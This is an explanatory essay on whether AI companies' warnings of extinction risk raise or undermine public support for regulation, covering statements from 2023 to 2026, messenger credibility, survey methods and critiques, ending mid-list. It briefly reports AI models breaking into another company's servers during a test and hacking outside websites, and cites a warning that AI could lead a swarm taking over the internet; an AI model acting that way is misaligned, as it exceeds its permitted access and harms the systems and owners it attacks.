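# Do AI companies' warnings of existential risk build or erode support for regulation?

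## What the companies have said, and what counts as support for regulation

Since 2023 the heads of the largest artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could end humanity. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An industry warning is a public statement by an AI company, its leaders or its current staff that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Companies rarely talk this way about what they sell, and people disagree about how the warnings affect public support for regulation. Some think they build support, others think they steer governments toward rules that suit the companies, and others expect a backlash against the message and whoever delivers it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

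### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The best-known industry warning is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but no leader of Meta did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are the two most cited computer scientists in the world, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

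Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, contrasted the one-sentence May statement with a letter from two months earlier, in which Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a six-month halt to the training of more advanced systems. The May statement names no policy. Someone could sign it and still oppose a pause, a licensing scheme or a new agency, which probably helps explain why rival chief executives, a member of Congress and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben all signed it.

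In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about "serious risks". They also objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In November 2025 OpenAI warned of "potentially catastrophic" risk from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across almost every kind of thinking) and urged the leading companies to adopt shared safety principles, according to Particle.news in *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the risks. "Humanity needs to wake up", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and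 he argued that the money in AI makes it very hard for anyone to restrain the technology.

In June 2026 the companies began to talk about slowing AI development. Researchers at Anthropic's in-house institute wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI ..." (quoted in *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes*, 2026). This would give more time to social institutions and to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Within days, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out their company's own plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* highlighted the plan's suggestion of an international body able to slow development. The same month, Amodei published an essay and a legislative proposal on testing the most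 capable models.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. Senior executives were among them (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By mid-August the companies had all adopted the word "pacing", according to Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI had paused some of its work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

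On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Later that week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On Friday, Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, published a warning that humanity might not survive the transition to superintelligence.

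Amodei's call for slower work appeared on Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that investing in safety measures was no longer enough and that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be capable of leading a swarm that could take over the internet. His plan had three parts, which AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) laid out:

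- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee.
- The US government considers waiving antitrust law so that competitors can agree on safety standards.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies do not speed up while American ones slow down.

Altman committed OpenAI to the outside evaluators the same day. That weekend he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and said that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, 2026). He named two dangers, a loss of control over powerful systems and the concentration of AI's power in a few hands (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

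On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow, and that companies would need to have safeguards in place before each increase. Hours earlier Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had offered principles for legislation and some steps that Anthropic would take alone. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described two of these steps. Anthropic would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to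 improve later ones.

The requests attached to the warnings have become more specific. The one-sentence warning of 2023 gave people no particular policy to support. By the end of 2026, they could choose among a testing law, an antitrust waiver, an international body and a ceiling on capability, as well as several steps the companies said they would take without a law.

### Four kinds of messenger

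The messenger is the person or body an audience attributes a message to. Chief executives, current staff, people who have resigned and outside scientists have all given much the same warning about AI, but an audience has different reasons to believe or doubt each.

A chief executive knows what the company is building, can change its course, and has the most to gain or lose. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for slower work, so a listener may suspect that the warnings help sell the shares. This is perceived self-interest, the belief that the messenger gains if the audience accepts the message. It can be strong even when the messenger is sincere. A listener may also wonder why someone who is so worried and can change the company's course does not simply stop. Landymore's report on Altman's November proposal opens with a joke about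 this.

Current staff see the work at first hand but do not run the company. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Employees depend on their employer for pay and often for shares, so they too can be seen as self-interested, though speaking out may also harm them. Staff and leadership can overlap. Pachocki, who directs OpenAI's research, signed the July letter as an employee. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 people, 533 of them at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Of the total, 267 were anonymous, so readers could not weigh their seniority or motives.

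People who resign can point to something they gave up. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios, which published *Scoop* (2026) the day after his post. He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. An audience that hears a resignation as an accusation can easily miss this distinction. Some resignations are less specific. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic and left in February 2026, wrote of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises", in a letter that the NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) described as reflective and poetic.

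Outside scientists have no employer in the industry to promote or defend. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". But he is not fully independent of the industry, because he worked at Google for a decade before leaving in 2023.

Strictly, a warning from Hinton or from Coxon after his resignation is not an industry warning, but audiences may not make that distinction. When Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon, he attributed the fear to "the very people building this technology". The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* blurs the distinction further by listing Hassabis and Amodei with Hinton and Bengio under "AI Scientists", while Altman appears under "Other Notable Figures". If the statement changed anyone's mind,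 the statement alone does not show whether the professors or the executives persuaded them.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that warnings "work" or "backfire" can mean at least five things. The table gives illustrative survey questions for each.

| Outcome | What it is | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI | Worry about what AI may do | How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction? |
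| Trust in the messenger | Belief that the speaker is honest and knows the subject | How far do you trust this company's chief executive to tell the truth about AI? |
| Support for regulation in general | Approval of government rules for AI, with none named | Should the government regulate AI more than it does now? |
| Support for a particular rule | Approval of a named measure | Should a company have to pass an independent safety test before it releases a new model? |
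| Salience | The weight people give the issue when they vote, donate or contact a politician | Which issues will matter most to your vote? |

Policy support includes support for regulation in general and support for a particular rule. Concern about AI is different, although advocates often infer support from concern. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure shows a high level of concern, but not whether those people wanted a law, trusted the government to write one, or would have changed their vote over it.

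Dave Karpf's response to Amodei shows how one warning can push these outcomes in different directions. Karpf has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, and in Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He wants regulation and calls the current situation a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and according to the column's summary, readers should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Karpf therefore combines high concern and general support for regulation with low trust in Amodei. He may also oppose a particular measure, since he questions whether the industry should police itself and Amodei wants competitors to be free to set safety standards together.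 Karpf is one reader, and he held firm views about technology companies long before September, so his column is evidence that this combination is possible but little evidence of how common it is.

Altman's remarks could also leave a listener more worried about AI but less convinced that a law is urgent, having heard that the companies will coordinate before Congress acts. A survey that asked only about worry would make the warning look successful.

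Salience is the hardest of the five to observe. Large majorities can approve of a rule that will decide almost nobody's vote, and a politician can safely ignore them. Coxon's resignation post drew attention, with more than 115 million views by the next day, but a legislator cannot tell from the view count whether anyone who saw it will call the office or remember it when voting in November.

### How researchers measure the effect of a message

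A survey experiment can test whether a chief executive's warning raises support for mandatory safety tests. The researcher recruits, say, 2,000 people, and a computer randomly picks half of them to read the warning. The rest read nothing, or a text about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question about safety tests. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in age, party and earlier opinions, apart from random variation, so a clear difference in their answers is due to the warning. Simply comparing people who have heard the warning with people who haven't would be misleading, because those who follow AI news already differ from those who don't.

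The usual summary of the result is the average treatment effect. It is the difference between the average answer if everyone had read the message and the average answer if no one had. No person can both read and not read the warning, so researchers estimate the effect from the groups:

average treatment effect ≈ average answer in the message group − average answer in the comparison group

If 60 percent of the readers support safety tests, against 55 percent in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4.3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be below one point or above nine. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 4,700 people per group. The margin matters when someone claims that one message raises support by a point or two more than another.

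An average treatment effect of zero can also mean that a warning raised support by ten points in one half of the public and lowered it by ten in the other half. Researchers who suspect a backlash therefore look at groups such as Democrats and Republicans separately, although anyone who checks enough groups will find some differences by chance.

To learn whether the messenger matters, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change only the name attached to them. If an executive's text is about extinction and a scientist's is about lost jobs, a difference in the answers could come from the messenger or from the risk frame, which is the kind of harm a message puts first. Most survey experiments also measure opinion minutes after people read an assigned text. Outside the survey, people scroll past warnings, forget them, or soon hear a rebuttal.

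In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two options side by side, such as two proposed AI laws, and choose one. A computer randomly assigns each option's features, such as who enforces the law, what it requires, which companies it covers, and who endorses it. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much a single feature changes the chance that people pick an option, averaged over the other features. This can show, for instance, whether an endorsement from OpenAI helps or hurts a bill. But respondents usually have to choose one of the two, even if they want no law at all, so the results only show preferences between laws.

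Best-worst ranking, also called MaxDiff, is a survey method for ranking a list of items. Respondents see a few items from the list, perhaps four arguments for regulating AI, and mark the most and the least convincing, then do the same with another four. The method is efficient because two marks on four items settle five of the six possible pairings, leaving open only the order of the middle two. A simple score for each argument is the number of times people chose it as most convincing minus the number of times they chose it as least convincing, all divided by the number of times it appeared. The scores are relative, so the top argument on a weak list may persuade nobody. They are also based on which arguments people *say* are convincing, and people are not always good judges of what would change their minds. A randomised comparison, in which some people read the argument and others do not,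 is a better test of whether it changes minds.

Ordinary polls measure opinion well, but they are much weaker at showing what changed it. A poll taken at the end of September 2026, for example, would come after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Altman's remarks. It would also come after a summer in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems, after Anthropic's disclosure that people had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and after President Trump had publicly dismissed the extinction fears. If concern was higher than in the spring, any of these could have raised it, or it could have been rising for a year. A change in the question's wording or in who agreed to answer could also produce a shift by itself.

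If a survey was already running on 8 September, researchers could come closer to isolating the effect of Coxon's post by comparing people who answered on the 7th with people who answered on the 9th, before Amodei had published anything. This assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike and that nothing else important happened in between. By the 13th it would be too late to separate the effect of the resignation from that of the chief executives' replies to it.

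## The view that warnings from AI companies build support

Five days after Amodei's September essay, Carson (2026) argued in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the latest warnings made it harder to claim that regulation could wait. For years the warnings had come from outside researchers and policymakers, he wrote, but now they were coming from two chief executives and people who had worked inside the leading companies. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to require companies to report serious incidents during training, to guarantee independent auditors access, and to set binding standards for internal tests.

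The view consists of four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The first is that the people who make the technology know it best. The second is that a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its own interest. The third is that such a warning gives journalists a story and politicians a justification for acting. The fourth is that campaigners can then quote the warning.

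### Why a maker's warning might persuade

Most people judge AI by the products they use. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalled a British parliamentary staffer who thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". But Carson worries most about the models that companies are still training and testing, which the public never sees. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, wrote that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now consider their companies' strongest models too dangerous to release. Outsiders cannot check this. Even a hostile opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, granted that Amodei's position as "the ultimate insider" gives him credibility with his audience.

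Agreement between rivals can add to that credibility. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the July letter was striking because staff from bitterly rival companies had signed it. But its 1,134 signatories did not all reach their views independently, since researchers move between these companies and read the same work. Insiders also know more about what their models do today than about whether AI will end humanity within a decade.

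AI companies' warnings are said to go against their own interest because most businesses have fought limits on competition, while Anthropic and OpenAI are now asking for them, as VandeHei and Allen noted. The usual contrast is with the tobacco industry. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks the AI companies' warnings are also a defence against regulation, by a different method.

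A made-up example shows why the listener's guess about motives matters so much. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. The listener also thinks an executive would warn the public 60 percent of the time if the danger were real, but only 10 percent of the time if it were not, because a false alarm would hurt the business. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

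chance of danger after the warning = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60 percent

Suppose the listener then reads ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), in which experts said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour when they needed new capital. The listener decides that an executive would warn half the time even if there were no danger. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 lowers the answer to 23 percent. Suspicion has removed most of the warning's effect, but the listener is still slightly more worried than before the warning. The warning would reduce the worry only if the listener thought executives were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. People may react to a speaker they dislike in ways this arithmetic leaves out, and only experiments can show how often they do.

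### From a news story to a campaign

Amodei and others had given Axios similar warnings for years, but it was the resignation post of Coxon, a junior employee, that dominated the national conversation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed this to the post's tone and timing, and reported that the post became far more explosive when Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with it. The article also suggested that the public hears the odds differently from researchers. Among researchers, a 10 percent chance of extinction can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

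The preamble to the 2023 statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, acknowledged that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers hoped the statement would "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, meaning that people would know this and also know that others knew it. A legislator who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish, but can cite the heads of the companies once they have voiced the same worry.

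In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican whose Senate committee oversees the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, used the companies' position to argue against the Republican leadership: "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". In late November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after further reports of alarm inside the companies, as Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.

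Some of these politicians already wanted rules. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had tied the employees' July letter to his bill for an AI "kill switch". He used the September warnings to press a case he had already made. Calls for rules from legislators with no earlier interest in AI would be better evidence that the warnings gave politicians permission to call for them. A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". But the same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, so doubting the prediction did not rule out supporting some action.

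The most detailed account of how campaigners use the warnings comes from García Martínez, who works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. She briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She advises against opening with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the listener asks "How so?" and the lobbyist lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she reads out the 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories, pointing out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. When a parliamentarian objects that the executives are hyping their products, she cites Hinton and Bengio, and employees who gave up shares to speak. One in three lawmakers she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledged the extinction concern and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems.

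That is a high rate for a statement that people had told the group no lawmaker would sign. But it does not show how much the executives' names contributed, because every briefing also included other material, such as polls, press cuttings and comparisons with aircraft and medicines, and no comparison group heard the same case without the names. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk may also be unusually open to the case.

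ControlAI has used the same approach elsewhere. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to ControlAI (2026). On its American campaign page, ControlAI tells visitors that "even the CEOs of AI companies" warn of extinction, and then asks for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. Campaigners can thus use the companies' warnings to argue for a policy that the executives have not asked for.

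### Garrison Lovely's case that the warnings are sincere

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely disputed a common suspicion that executives talk about extinction to make their products look powerful or to put off regulation. He argued in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that if such talk served large technology firms, their leaders should be doing a great deal of it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, and Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who said explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven.

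Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. If the story is accurate, at least one executive with a lot to lose thought that such warnings could make regulation more likely. Zuckerberg's public position has changed little since. The Next Web reported that in July 2026, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, Zuckerberg described rival laboratories' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Microsoft has moved further towards supporting regulation. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios in late 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation".

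The second part of the argument is that several founders voiced their fears before they had much to sell. Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist from its founding, has thought about the risks for more than two decades, according to TIME. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he called for governments to regulate its development. That June he told a conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", a remark Galef (2015) recorded in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*. Amodei dates his work on the risks to 2016, well before he co-founded Anthropic.

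Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023 that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and in October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go. Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allowed that their views might have changed. Either way, it fits poorly with the theory that the warnings were a sales pitch, since the founders gave fewer of them when they had more to sell. An employee at one of the companies, who had discussed the subject privately with most of the people involved, told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine.

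The early statements are the best evidence. The silence of the largest firms is weaker evidence because firms differ in what they could gain. A company that sells phones gains little from talk of extinction, while a laboratory raising money to build the most powerful AI in the world might benefit from seeming close to something momentous. The argument that companies softened their warnings is also weaker now, because in 2026 the warnings grew louder just as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. Amodei explains the change differently, saying that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from a slowdown, whereas AI now speeds up its own development and has attacked other companies' systems. The timing fits both explanations. Lovely makes a strong case that the founders were worried to begin with, but that does not establish why they spoke as they did in September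 2026.

Executives' sincerity does not guarantee that their warnings will affect the public, since an audience cannot observe it. Sincerity matters more in the long run, because if leaked messages showed that the executives had invented the danger, every politician and campaigner who had quoted them would have to defend having done so.

### Fight for the Future: distrust the executives, believe the danger

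Campaigners can use executives' warnings without trusting the executives. Two days after Amodei's essay, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should take them seriously when they call their technology dangerous, and should urgently demand strict regulation.

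Greer may believe AI executives about the danger, despite finding them untrustworthy, because she treats their warning as an admission. People commonly believe what a company concedes against itself even when they discount what it says in its own favour. She also has other grounds for concern, such as the harm she says AI companies have already done.

Greer does not accept that the companies should design the rules. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected, and to write laws that neither undermine open source models nor entrench the largest companies. A warning can therefore build support for regulation without building trust in the company, and it can even strengthen demand for rules the company would dislike. Lovely responded similarly to the employees' July letter. He welcomed it in Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*,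 but called a pause button "wholly inadequate" because he wants the effort to build human-level AI to stop altogether.

Fight for the Future's statement shows how an organisation can draw on both distrust and concern to demand laws. But like Karpf, the group held firm views before September, so its statement is not evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, industry warnings should raise people's concern about AI and, with it, their policy support. Distrust of the companies may reduce these increases but should not eliminate either one. Each of the four claims also implies its own prediction.

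| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers know the technology best | A warning raises concern more when people learn that it comes from someone who builds AI | The same words work as well, or better, from someone with no inside knowledge |
| The seller speaks against interest | A warning persuades more when people believe the speaker will lose by it | Belief in the speaker's gain or loss makes no difference |
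| Journalists get a story and politicians get permission | Coverage grows, and politicians who had been silent call for rules | Only politicians who already wanted rules speak up |
| Campaigners can quote it | An appeal for a rule wins more support when it quotes the companies | The quotation adds nothing, or puts people off |

Warnings may not raise support for regulation much where support is already high. In a UK survey that García Martínez used in her briefings, 87 percent of people already wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. A warning might instead make people hold that opinion more strongly or make the issue more salient to them. But if concern rose sharply while support stayed at 50 percent, where it had room to grow, the view's prediction would have failed.

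The prediction about distrust is better tested by a survey experiment among people who already distrust Altman than by asking whether people trust him, since many could distrust him and still want the law he says is needed. If his warning still raises their concern and their support for regulation, distrust has not cancelled the effect. Lovely described how the prediction could fail when he said in July 2026, on Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, that scepticism about Musk and Altman "generalizes to skepticism towards the underlying technology". People who react this way conclude that AI cannot do what the executives fear, and so see less need for rules against it.

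## The view that the warnings serve the companies

Critics make several arguments that the warnings serve the companies. Talk of extinction may advertise how powerful AI is, draw attention away from the harm AI already does, or lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. People often combine these arguments, although they are hard to reconcile. A company trying to distract lawmakers wants fewer rules, one trying to shut out competitors wants more, and one seeking only publicity may have no preference.

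### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) summarises it as criticism that both depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. The critic accepts what the makers say their product can do and disputes only whether that is good. Readers who cannot check the makers' claims then hear them again from someone who is not selling anything.

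*To Be, Or Not To Be?* is about regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise. One of its cases is emotion AI, which companies market as able to read people's feelings. Suppose campaigners warn that the police will use it to read the emotions of crowds at protests, and they win a ban on that use. Employers could still use the software to judge job applicants, and the ban would support the manufacturers' claim that it works. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act had a similar weakness because they focused on mass emotional manipulation. Advocates then turned legislators' attention to the harm emotion AI was already doing.

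The term fits executives a little awkwardly, because Vinsel was complaining about critics. In 2024, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he made the related complaint that scholars who deplore technology's harms often choose to study "emerging" products that few people use and that are not yet hurting anyone. An AI executive who warns of extinction is both critic and seller. A Vice podcast that discussed Vinsel's essay made this connection, remarking that people talk of ruin "when they're selling something".

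Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they would rather avoid, so that bystanders think they are strong. But Rushkoff also told the magazine, "They mean well. Most of them." His objection is therefore compatible with Garrison Lovely's evidence that the founders were sincerely worried, since a sincere warning can advertise a product as well as an insincere one can.

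The publicity can benefit companies even if no law follows. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, write that talk of existential risk helps technology companies by making their products seem sophisticated, lending prestige to their jobs and encouraging investment. Academics and campaigners who repeat the warnings may be helping the companies without meaning to. Nobody can yet disprove predictions about artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across a wide range of tasks), whether they promise benefits or warn of harm, because it does not exist. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that uncertainty about the technology helps to sustain speculative investment.

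A warning can be true even if it helps the company that gives it. Vaccine makers gain when people fear measles, but measles is still dangerous. Criti-hype, or criticism that accepts makers' claims about their technology, is a mistake only where those claims are inflated. The claims are inflated for emotion AI but harder to dismiss for AI agents that had hacked into outside websites by September 2026. Those incidents are evidence of what AI can do now. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will end humanity, so the charge of hype still has some merit against confident predictions of extinction.

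Defenders of the warnings sometimes overreach too. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects a critic's accusation that Elon Musk raised fears about AI to win the technical race or sell products, because Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the accusation. The donation is good evidence that he was worried early, but it does not show that his warnings had no commercial use.

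*To Be, Or Not To Be?* concedes that exaggerated threats may sway the public and perhaps the government, but it argues that they lead to the wrong law.

### Distraction from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about harms AI causes now. Baker listed biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and damage to the climate among those harms. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, reached a similar view after answering a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, and later regretted taking part. Half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, van Erven called vague notions of such risks a "smokescreen" hiding more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey,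 replied that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

Van Erven and Grace disagree about whether attention is a fixed quantity. If a parliamentary committee has only one afternoon for AI, any time it spends on extinction leaves less for hiring software. But warnings of extinction might lead a committee that would otherwise have ignored AI to hold a hearing, and it might spend half of that hearing on hiring software.

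Executives get more of the public's attention than their critics do. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the New York Times in which 67 percent of quotations came from commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. That gives executives a large say in which risks readers hear about, though the figures do not cover which risks they discussed.

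Nicolas Kayser-Bril's essay for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, is the most developed version of the distraction argument. When Meta and YouTube were accused in court in March 2026 of designing addictive products, they argued, as the tobacco industry had, that the evidence was too weak. Kayser-Bril argues that when the subject is AI, companies have stopped asking for more evidence of current harm and instead talk about a far larger harm that has not happened. He finds no precedent for this, since even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk or the size of an accident.

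Kayser-Bril bases his account of the companies' motive on timing. In the spring of 2023 the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. These problems looked small beside extinction, and the companies could add that only they knew how to control what they had built. Kayser-Bril points out that official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the May statement, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how powerful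 the story was and kept telling it.

The order of events suggests a link, but ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023 and gave governments a separate reason to think about much more powerful AI. Kayser-Bril does not show that fear of extinction led von der Leyen to weaken the act, and such fear would be a strange reason to weaken it.

Birhane and colleagues, who are just as critical of the companies, offer some evidence against Kayser-Bril's claim that existential risk became the industry's most successful strategy. They searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for ways industry influences regulation and for the arguments people use to justify it. They found 249 instances of influence. The most frequent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it conflicts with the national interest. None of these is a warning about extinction. However,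 the researchers did not try to measure how much influence the companies have, and news reports are an imperfect record of what lobbyists say in private.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from its premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
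- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It allows companies to steer discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write bills about future AI.

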